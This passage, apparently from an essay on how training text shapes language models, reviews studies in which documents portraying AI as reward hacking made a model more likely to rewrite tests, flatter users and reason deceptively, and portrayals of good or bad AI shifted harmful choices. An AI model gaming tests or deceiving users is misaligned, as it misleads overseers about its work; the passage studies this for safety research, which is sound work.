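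The same problem affects the comparison between stages of training. For English answers, 96.4 percent of the matching documents came from pretraining and only 2.8 percent from tuning. Tuning uses far less text, chosen to change how the model answers, so it could have a large effect on moral judgments while supplying few matches.

### Text that describes how AI behaves

Experiments that change the training text and then measure behavior come closer to showing cause. Several recent ones vary how the text describes AI systems. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated one set of documents that described Claude as often reward hacking, and another that described it as never doing so. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests a program is supposed to pass. The documents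 discussed the behavior without giving examples to copy.

Further training on the first set made a model more likely to cheat, flatter users and reason deceptively, while training on the second set made it less likely to do so. The training that Anthropic usually applies afterwards removed the worst behavior, such as overwriting tests. Some subtler effects remained, including a slightly greater tendency to reason about how to maximize the reward.

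In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and, from the start of training, added machine-written documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then gave the models written scenarios and counted how often the models chose the harmful action. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 percent, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training shrank these differences but did not remove them.

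Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried something close to Arnett's content warnings in *Safety Pretraining*. They rewrote harmful web pages to put the content in context, and added text explaining why a request was harmful. Attempts to elicit harmful answers from their 1.7-billion-parameter models succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, down from 38.8 percent. They combined several methods, including labels on harmful text, so the drop doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

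None of these experiments compares edited with unedited text. Their documents were also concentrated on the behavior that the researchers later tested, so ordinary newspapers would presumably have a weaker effect. But the results suggest that accurate text could still set a bad example of conduct. For a model learning how an AI behaves, an unedited story about an honest robot might be a better example than a carefully checked article about a chatbot that lied to its users, even though only the article is true.

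An experiment that tested the effect of editing more directly would keep the facts and subjects the same and change only the writers' habits. In one version of the corpus, writers would name their sources and concede errors, and in the other they would do neither. Researchers could train a model on each version and, both before and after tuning, point out errors in its answers, such as a wrong year for when le Carré's father stood for Parliament. They could then count how many of its replies acknowledged the error.
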